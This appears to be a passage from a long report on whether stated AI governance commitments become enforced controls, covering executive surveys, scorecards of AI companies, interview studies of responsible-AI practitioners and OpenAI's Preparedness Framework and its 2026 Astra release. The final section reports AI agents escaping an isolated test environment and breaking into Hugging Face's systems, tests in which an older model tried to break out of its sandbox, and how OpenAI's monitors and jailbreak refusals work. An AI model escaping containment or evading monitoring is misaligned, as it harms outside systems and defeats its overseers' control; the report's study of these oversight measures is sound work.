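Survey results also depend on who responds. In the Grant Thornton survey, 54% of chief operating officers were concerned about regulatory uncertainty over AI agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. The technology chiefs were also five times as likely as the operating chiefs to say that the workforce was fully ready for AI. The 950 respondents included 390 people from operations, 313 from finance, 234 from IT and 13 chief executives or managing partners. A different mix of roles would have produced different results for the same companies.

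Questions about confidence are weaker still. Grant Thornton asked leaders whether they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, but there is no agreed standard for AI audits, so each respondent had to guess what the audit would require. Later in its report, the firm tells executives that organizations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass such an audit, although the survey recorded only how confident respondents were of passing.

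Survey sponsors EY and Grant Thornton sell advice and assurance, so companies that worry about a governance gap are potential clients. Grant Thornton's report ends with five questions and places any organization whose leader answers "no" to even one in the "AI proof gap". Executives, however, have reason to describe their own companies favorably. These biases push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how strong either is, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

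The surveys also don't sample the economy at random. Grant Thornton surveyed 100 people per industry in most industries, so private equity counts for as much as manufacturing. EY's four-point margin of error for its technology poll accounts for random sampling error, but not for any difference between people who agree to online business surveys and those who don't.

A better survey would ask about events. Neely suggests that leaders ask their own teams when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. A truthful answer includes a project and a date that an auditor could look up.

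### Scoring the White House commitments

Scorecards don't rely on executives grading themselves. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models with simulated attacks (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft. The other commitments cover outside reports of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on major problems such as climate change. The White House attached no penalties and created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

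*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, because the wording was too loose to grade directly. For example, the passage that promises research on societal risks also commits the companies to strengthen their trust and safety teams, further research on AI safety, improve privacy and protect children, and the paper turns each of these four promises into an indicator.

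They then searched for evidence on each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received a 1 if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if the documents were insufficient or the researchers found none. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that every company had the same control over its score.

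The average score was 53%, though other versions of the paper give 52% or 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four indicators). The average for weight security was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points.

A company could score 0 without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons for saying little about how it detects theft by its own staff, which is one of the indicators for weight security. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. The 17% combines the effects of weak security, secrecy and the promise's limited relevance to some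 companies, in unknown proportions.

A document describing the trust and safety team's work is enough for a company to score 1 on the indicator for empowering that team, even if managers routinely ignore the team's advice. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release. The closest one covers whether a company reports on the adversarial testing it used to decide whether deployment was appropriate. A company could therefore score 100% without an approval gate, and a company with a strict gate would score badly if it kept the gate secret.

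The study has no baseline, and some companies may already have run red-teaming exercises and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their actions about six months after making a commitment and say what they changed because of it. They also recommend that a commitment state what evidence would count as fulfilling it, which is the same evidence test that applies to an approval gate.

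### Grading frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies in more depth. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, graded each company from A to F in each domain. They graded against absolute standards and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

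One domain is safety frameworks, the published rules in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) states which model capabilities require which safeguards. The table shows each company's grade in this domain, its overall score out of 4.3, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the questionnaire |
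|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

Unlike the White House scorecard, the index deals directly with gates. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. The institute concludes that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which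 internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of executives, and it found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. All three problems involve the decider or the default, two of the five tests of a binding gate, and publishing more test results would not fix them.

Because the institute repeats its assessment about twice a year with mostly the same indicators, it can also detect when companies weaken their pledges. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach their red lines. A scorecard that compared conduct only with the current wording would miss such changes, because a company that rewrites a pledge before it applies never breaks it.

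The method is seriously limited because the grades still depend mainly on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the questionnaire supplements public policies, research and company disclosures. The five companies that answered it took the top five places. Companies with good practices may be glad to describe them, or answering may improve the grade by giving graders more to credit. The 37 indicators include answering the questionnaire and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is a public position rather than a control.

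Some grades reflect the regulation a company operates under. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework but received a D- for safety frameworks, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Grades may also change because the test changed. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in this edition, so a company whose overall grade has fallen since the winter of 2025 may not have become less careful about releases.

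Expert judgment also makes the index harder to replicate than a list of yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues' indicators are crude, but another team could apply them to the same documents and compare the results item by item. The index's seven experts, each using their own weights, can recognize that a framework lacks substance even when it has every expected heading, but readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

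### How far the numbers support "rarely"

None of these studies measured how often a stated commitment becomes an enforced control. The surveys by the arbitration institute, Grant Thornton and Deloitte used different samples, but all put the share of organizations with broadly working governance at about one in five. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each figure is the share of respondents who chose a very favorable description ("effective", "very confident", "mature"), and many people avoid the top of any scale.

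The surveys support the weaker claim that formal policies are far more common than policies executives consider effective. In the arbitration institute's survey, about one in four organizations with a policy called it effective. Executives are unlikely to have produced this gap by judging themselves too harshly, though the sponsors' choice of questions may have widened it.

Half the respondents at large technology companies reported a formal power to stop a project, so "rarely" is harder to defend for that control. The word may be accurate for gates that pass all five tests, but no survey covered all five. The surveys also didn't measure how many projects a gate had refused in the past year, or what proportion of releases went through by exception. The scorecards can't supply this information because they cover only 16 and nine companies, nearly all of them prominent AI developers, and reveal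 little about what happens inside them.

### Differences between companies

The clearest difference in the surveys is between organizations that use AI heavily and those that have barely started. In the arbitration institute's survey, 63% of organizations with extensive AI deployment had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those with limited deployment. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of organizations with fully integrated AI were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 7% of those still piloting it.

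Grant Thornton concludes that leading companies built governance early and that this let them expand their use of AI. It describes the groups it surveyed as the same organizations at different stages. But it surveyed each group only once, in the same few weeks of early 2026, so its data can't show that any company moved between stages. Heavy use may also come first, leading to incidents and customer demands that prompt companies to build controls.

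A third factor could also produce the whole difference. Suppose there are 100 companies in heavily regulated industries, with old and well-staffed risk departments, and 100 other companies. Of the regulated companies, 80% have fully integrated AI and 80% are confident about an audit. Of the others, 20% have fully integrated AI and 10% are confident. Suppose also that integration and confidence are unrelated within each group.

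- Of the 100 companies with integrated AI, 80 are regulated and 20 are not. The confident ones number 64 + 2 = 66.
- Of the 100 companies without it, 20 are regulated and 80 are not. The confident ones number 16 + 8 = 24.

A survey could find that 66% of companies with integrated AI were confident, compared with 24% of the rest, even if integrating AI had no effect on confidence. Real companies that are further along with AI may also be larger, richer or better managed, and the published comparisons don't separate these influences.

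Company size is a likely reason for some of the differences in survey answers and scorecard results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Of those at companies with revenue below $5 billion, 90% said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. The White House scorecard has a similar pattern. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and companies that signed the commitments earlier also tended to score higher. The high scorers are mostly rich companies with staff to write safety documents, and the commitments suited their business better than that of a software company like Adobe.

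The survey by EY and Oxford Economics comes closest to measuring controls in operation rather than the existence of policies. Among organizations where an AI agent had taken an incorrect action, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. These results show associations, not causes, according to EconoTimes. Only 6% of respondents, or about 105 organizations, had the full set of controls, and the same people reported both the controls and their success.

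The arbitration institute asked respondents what most separates organizations with effective AI governance from those that struggle. Strong collaboration among legal, technical and business teams ranked first, at 68%, and adequate resources ranked last, at 6%. The institute infers that resources do not explain the failure to put policies into practice. But the question measures opinion, and many respondents were senior lawyers. Legal departments take part in AI governance decisions at only 35% of the organizations, compared with 80% for IT. These lawyers know what it is like to hear about a system late in its development, but they may be less aware of engineers' lack of time for testing. Collaboration also takes staff time, which is a resource. Neither answer covers authority, since a lawyer can attend every meeting about a product and still have no power to stop its launch.

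## What people who work on responsible AI inside companies report

Researchers have interviewed people who work on responsible AI inside companies about their dealings with product teams. The interviews are too few to measure how often companies break their promises, but they give the best available account of how public commitments weaken during product development. Surveys can record that an ethics specialist took part in a decision, but not what happened when the specialist asked for a delay.

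### The people behind the interviews

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people whose work touched on responsible AI, at 19 organizations. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some got people in meetings to listen by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

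The work has become more formal since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers found bias by accident or raised it in casual conversation. Since 2023, many more practitioners have described designated specialists and regular fairness tests, and some have performance goals that include documentation. But practitioners in recent studies still report too little training and support from their organizations.

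Two newer studies look beyond US technology companies. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assesses a multinational whose business units run their own AI projects. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with practitioners and advisers in Switzerland. The table compares them with the baseline and three US-centered studies.

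| Study | Participants | Period | A limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners, 21 of them in the US | Late 2019 | Participants recommended one another |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies | Published 2023 | The researchers contacted over 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements |
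| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 AI ethics professionals at eight US technology companies | February–July 2023 | The researchers did not seek out legal or policy teams |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 US product managers, plus a survey of 303 people in product roles | Published 2026 | Participants described their own conduct, and Google funded the study |
| Jafari Meimandi and colleagues | Staff of a company with more than 50 business units | June 2024–May 2025 | Five of the nine authors work at the luxury group LVMH |
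| Viganò and colleagues | 11 interviewees and a workshop of 13 people | June–September 2024 | Several interviewees came from consultancies |

### No owner

A company might promise that its voice assistant will work equally well for all speakers without specifying who has to test it on different accents. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees recalled people responding to questions about fairness with "Whose job is this?"

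Hiring specialists may not be enough, because everyone else may then assume that the specialists are handling responsible AI. Product managers, usually at larger companies, told Smith and colleagues they trusted that some other team had already approved an AI tool. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams tried to hand them all the work, although only the product team understood the model. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

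People also disagree about who makes the decision. Ethics staff and engineers regard product managers as the gatekeepers. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior managers set, and they expected those managers to make the hard ethical decisions. If the senior managers believe that their ethics staff are handling those decisions, nobody makes them.

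At the multinational, the same problem occurred between headquarters and the business units. Headquarters' charter on explainability, fairness and privacy formally applied to every unit, but each unit had to work out its own way of complying. In 2024, headquarters was still developing a way to check compliance. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that the charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. High-risk projects often had no single escalation route, and a unit could deal with an incident without telling the others.

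Their remedy combines minimum standards for the group, central tools and reviews within each unit, and they advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control". This would show headquarters where the company uses AI, which it needs to know before it can control anything. But when a unit reviews its own projects, no one independent makes the decision. Headquarters had helped develop more than half of the AI systems in use across the units, so it could have made its help conditional on passing a test.

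In a small company, one person may be responsible for AI governance with little support. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where one AI governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical language. A workshop made colleagues aware of this work, but it gave the officer no extra capacity, and the officer kept final responsibility for compliance. Afterwards, seven of eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources.

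### Targets that reward launches

The voice assistant's product team probably has a launch date and a target for monthly users, but no target for error rates by accent. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping, and that stopping a launch without showing the team how to proceed was therefore a disaster. Volunteers in the 2019 interviews had trouble fitting their fairness work into their performance reviews.

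Many technology companies direct their teams with a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or user engagement. Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down, and he never saw strong enough evidence of this. Because the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted a change, the default was to leave the product as it was.

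Ethics staff also struggled to say what a good result would be. When they showed engineers a tool that compares a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers reasonably asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no legal or agreed answer. A gate's evidence standard has to specify the required result in advance.

### Review after the design is fixed

A specialist who sees a voice assistant while the team is still collecting recordings can ask for more speakers with regional accents. Two weeks before launch, the same request means new recordings, retraining and months of delay.

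Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them early, but teams often came to them after training a model. In Ahlawat and colleagues' account of how ethics staff adapt, one participant had learned to concentrate on fixes that a team could still make at the end, and spent less time recommending new data. Such fixes may leave the cause of a problem in place. At one company, staff introduced a company-wide blocklist (a filter that stops a product from handling certain terms) before public demonstrations, and it broke other systems.

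Reviewers may also lack the information to do an early review. One participant said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another had no access to a test version that behaved like the real product, and had to write software to collect the product's outputs from outside. With an approval gate, the product team would have to supply the evidence before it could launch.

### Advice without authority

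By 2023 some companies had formal release reviews with several checkpoints and named approvers, but having an approval step did not settle who would win a disagreement. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined procedures remembered the instructions before a major launch: the ethics team had three months, and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement requires little from the product team, whereas a fix may remove a feature or postpone a release. In a dispute over one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team considered the ability to handle them a selling point and kept it, but accepted the cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

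Several participants did not want the final say. They saw their job as supplying accurate analysis, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against usefulness and cost. They have a point, since an ethics specialist may know little about what customers need. But the product manager also has a launch target, which the head of model risk at the imaginary lender does not.

Ethics staff who lack authority rely on persuasion. One specialist told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Others worked out who had influence in a team and made sure that person came to the meeting. These methods work with curious or sympathetic colleagues, but some specialists gave up on indifferent teams, so two teams at the same company could treat the same problem differently.

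Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from employees to outside investors, a veto that nobody could overrule. A veto held by so many people might also stop harmless products, and it would have blocked the lender from replacing its faulty model in an emergency. Having one accountable approver and a log of overrides would address much of the same concern. The workshop attracted people already interested in responsible AI, and nobody tested the proposal.

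### Reorganizations, layoffs and personal risk

Influence that depends on relationships disappears when people leave or change roles. The intern on the engagement project had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Companies laid off several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants, some before the interviews and some afterwards. At one company, a senior employee who worked full-time on AI ethics lost their job, while a volunteer was informally asked to keep some of the work going. If the release software had required an accent test, that requirement could have stayed in place after the people who argued for it left.

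Someone who objects to a launch bears the consequences personally, while the benefit goes mostly to users who will never know. One specialist had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Others told Ali and colleagues that openly calling for more caution was risky because the normal process had no place for it. Women of color and other staff from marginalized groups described heavier pressure, partly because their own experience of discrimination made it harder to stay silent. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

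Getting around a check may carry much less risk than objecting. One of Viganò and colleagues' interviewees remarked that a business manager who badly wanted a project to survive might look for ways around the checks. The interviewee was imagining the manager's position and did not admit to doing this. If a company doesn't record overrides, that manager risks little, while a colleague who objects may lose a promotion.

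### What respondents say helped

Practitioners in most of these studies mention support from senior leaders. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had executives who pushed through fixes against product leaders' wishes. But this support can end when the executive leaves.

To measure such effects, Smith and colleagues asked survey respondents which conditions existed at their workplace and which of eight responsible AI practices they had adopted. After adjusting for company size and industry, they found that leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with greater use of every practice. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of most practices, and the association was strongest for expensive ones such as audits.

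The largest figure was an odds ratio of 14.44 between having a generative AI policy and conducting adversarial testing, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. Smith and colleagues describe this as making a practice up to fourteen times more likely, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43% of those with a policy did, which is between eight and nine times the rate.

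- Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053.
- Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 0.76.
- Odds of 0.76 correspond to a probability of 0.76 ÷ 1.76, or about 43%.

On that assumption, testing would be eight to nine times as common with a policy. The association would still be strong, but the same people reported both the policy and the testing, and a company that cares about safety may introduce both. The eight practices did not include delaying or refusing a launch.

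Ahlawat and colleagues report that legal requirements were the most effective way to get a product team to act. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. But relying on legal requirements also narrowed the work. Staff who had worked on explaining AI decisions to users had to switch to compliance, and one manager said that fairness work had virtually no chance if there was no legal risk and it would significantly hurt the product. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product" that software companies release early and improve later.

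Staff can lack the means to meet even a legal duty. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies of finance, healthcare and human resources and found that organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise.

Customers helped ethics teams when both wanted the same thing. Businesses don't want a language model that invents facts or insults people, so staff could present work on these faults as quality control. This argument is much weaker for a problem that affects a small group of users. Public crises also gave ethics teams unusual power, though often only after the harm had happened. One team turned an emergency filter for sensitive content into a longer project.

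The most durable help came from adding checks to steps that teams already had to complete. At one company, responsible AI review became part of a release process that already covered privacy, security and accessibility. The review was optional at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to find teams willing to try it. It became compulsory with support from leaders. Other companies built fairness measures into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that teams were more likely to use tools inside the platforms where they already worked. A product manager told Smith and colleagues about a tool that tracks each request for data and, after approval, adds a number to the product's record that security or compliance staff can look up. This is close to the approval number at the imaginary lender's gate, but the manager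 did not say whether the system blocks a launch without one.

Respondents disagree about how much of an obstacle money is. Costs were the most frequent problem in the Swiss interviews, where companies often had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated the time it would take. But the executives in the arbitration institute's survey ranked resources last. Several of the Swiss interviewees came from firms that sell advice on responsible AI, so they see clients when the costs come due, and they have an interest in larger budgets.

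### How the accounts compare with the theories

Much of this matches what the theories predict. Product managers who must ship products to be promoted neglect checks that nobody measures, as in the economists' model of measured and unmeasured work. Promises lose most of their force just before launch, when they have become harder to keep, as in time inconsistency. The success of legal arguments and the narrowing that follows resemble Edelman's account of companies that satisfy a law with procedures. The optional review that became compulsory is a small case of recoupling. The change required employees who believed in it and leaders willing to impose it.

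The agreement among these studies is partly a product of their method. Ali and colleagues went back over their interviews with decoupling theory in mind, and Ahlawat and colleagues used the same theory. Researchers who expect a gap between policy and practice are more likely to organize their material around one, so these studies are better as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it.

Ignorance explains some of the same facts. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge, while 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. Product managers who build on another company's model often can't find out what data went into it. Their company may fail to enforce its principle even though its leaders want to. A team that doesn't know what to test needs a clear standard rather than new incentives, but the standard won't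 help if the team loses its bonus by applying it.

### What interviews cannot establish

The number of people who describe a practice is a poor guide to the number of companies that have it. Ahlawat and colleagues cite seven participants as evidence that some companies had strict release procedures. To protect anonymity, they did not match participants with companies, so those seven could come from as few as two or as many as seven of the eight companies. More studies of the same kind don't solve this problem. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, while three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two were controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia.

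Respondents also know only part of what happened. Many ethics professionals told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. A team may have rejected their advice carelessly, or for a good reason that nobody passed on. People outside the ethics teams can give equally partial accounts. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticized his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. At the multinational, the researchers presented their assessment as a learning exercise so that staff would speak openly, but they couldn't check what staff told them because they had no direct access to the systems' code or data.

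Interviews also cannot establish whether a practice reduced harm. One social media company had no demographic data on its users, so its ethics team measured differences between individual users' experiences. The team hoped that reducing these differences would also reduce those between demographic groups, but it might not. Suppose the product scores 90 and 70 for two users in one group, and 80 and 60 for two users in another. After a change, it scores 82 and 78 in the first group, and 72 and 68 in the second. The gap between the highest and lowest scores has fallen from 30 points to 14, but the group averages are still 80 and 70. The staff could truthfully tell an interviewer that they had set a fairness metric and improved it, even though the second group was no better off on average.

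## How frontier developers' release gates have worked in practice

Interview studies don't name companies, so readers can't compare what someone said about a launch with the launch itself. Frontier developers, however, publish rules for releasing their most capable models and sometimes explain decisions about named models. OpenAI has left an unusually detailed record. In 2026 it had to apply its rules to a model it rated more dangerous than any earlier model, and it described much of what it did. Most of this record comes from OpenAI itself, so it covers what the company stopped better than what it let through.

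### The steps in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after its board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* adds that the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and that the board was at the top of the hierarchy.

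The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three capabilities and sets two thresholds for each: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model with High capability makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, which in cybersecurity could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

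A model goes through the gate in five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. For each test, OpenAI has fixed in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or laboratory studies.
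3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk.
4. The group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

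No test score can stop a release by itself, because OpenAI's advisory group weighs the scores with other evidence. This is reasonable, since a badly designed test can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. But the "sufficiently minimize" standard also has no numerical threshold, so the gate depends heavily on who makes the judgment. The advisers cannot refuse a launch, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule them, a power the Future of Life Institute has recommended removing.

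OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. Its list of public disclosures does not include the group's recommendation, so an outsider could read the full explanation of a launch without learning that leadership had overruled the group.

### The clause about rivals

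The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents this as a response to changes in the wider field. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

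The reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more release adds. Strict safeguards on one developer's model protect the public less if criminals can already get help from a rival's.

The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum may be low. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had barely changed, it could go down to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could then do likewise. The company with the weakest safeguards would therefore determine how far the others could lower theirs.

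This is the competition problem in the economists' account of broken promises, except that the company wrote the exception into its promise in advance. If a company has to announce that it is using the clause, critics can respond, which they could not do if it quietly changed a test's pass mark. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it justified the release of its first Critical model.

### An unmonitored model and a Critical one

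In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring this model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

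The failure was in the framework's trigger, which covers systems with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, including important agents that only staff use. The company therefore has to estimate a model's abilities before deciding how carefully to examine it, and the models that most need examination are the ones it has underestimated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on staff use of frontier models and on the main training runs, which the company considered the riskiest. Monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools.

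OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the usual tests had not caught beforehand. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest threshold in its framework, in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing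 a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and restarted a large run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said the safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra's most advanced cyber abilities would go first to a small group of testers.

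Astra's delay is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI rated its own model Critical, despite an obvious reason not to, and then delayed parts of the work on it for weeks.

The evidence test went less well. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, when it already suspected that Astra had crossed the line. It approved the safeguards on September 1, 25 days after the first warning, having worked out its standard while the model was on hold.

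Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how one reads "halt". It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On a strict reading, slowing down isn't halting. OpenAI could argue that the stricter controls were the standard, and that many tasks stayed paused until they met it. No one outside the company was responsible for deciding whether it had kept the rule.

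OpenAI reported large improvements for Astra. Before any other safeguard acted, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also modeled tests on the July attack, giving models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. The older model tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These comparisons are useful, but the post gives no figure for how many successful tricks would have been too many.

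### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security rules but gave no dollar figure. Since August, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough investigators.

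OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing used to run models rather than train them. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If monitored inference takes 30 of every 100 units of the company's computing, the monitoring takes another six. Even so, the overhead recurs and grows with use, and a rival that doesn't monitor avoids it. The control makes every later model slightly more expensive to develop, whether or not anything is wrong with that model.

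OpenAI's staff also had to move a large number of research tasks to safer environments while competitors continued their own work. No published comparison shows how far the company fell behind.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While Astra was on hold, a public disagreement arose over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that had run the framework's tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". According to OpenAI, research leaders for all three tracked risks report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

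The two accounts differ over whether the team still exists, but in both, senior people are in charge of separate subjects. In December 2025 the company had advertised for a single head of preparedness, who would build threat models, run capability tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed restrictions (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

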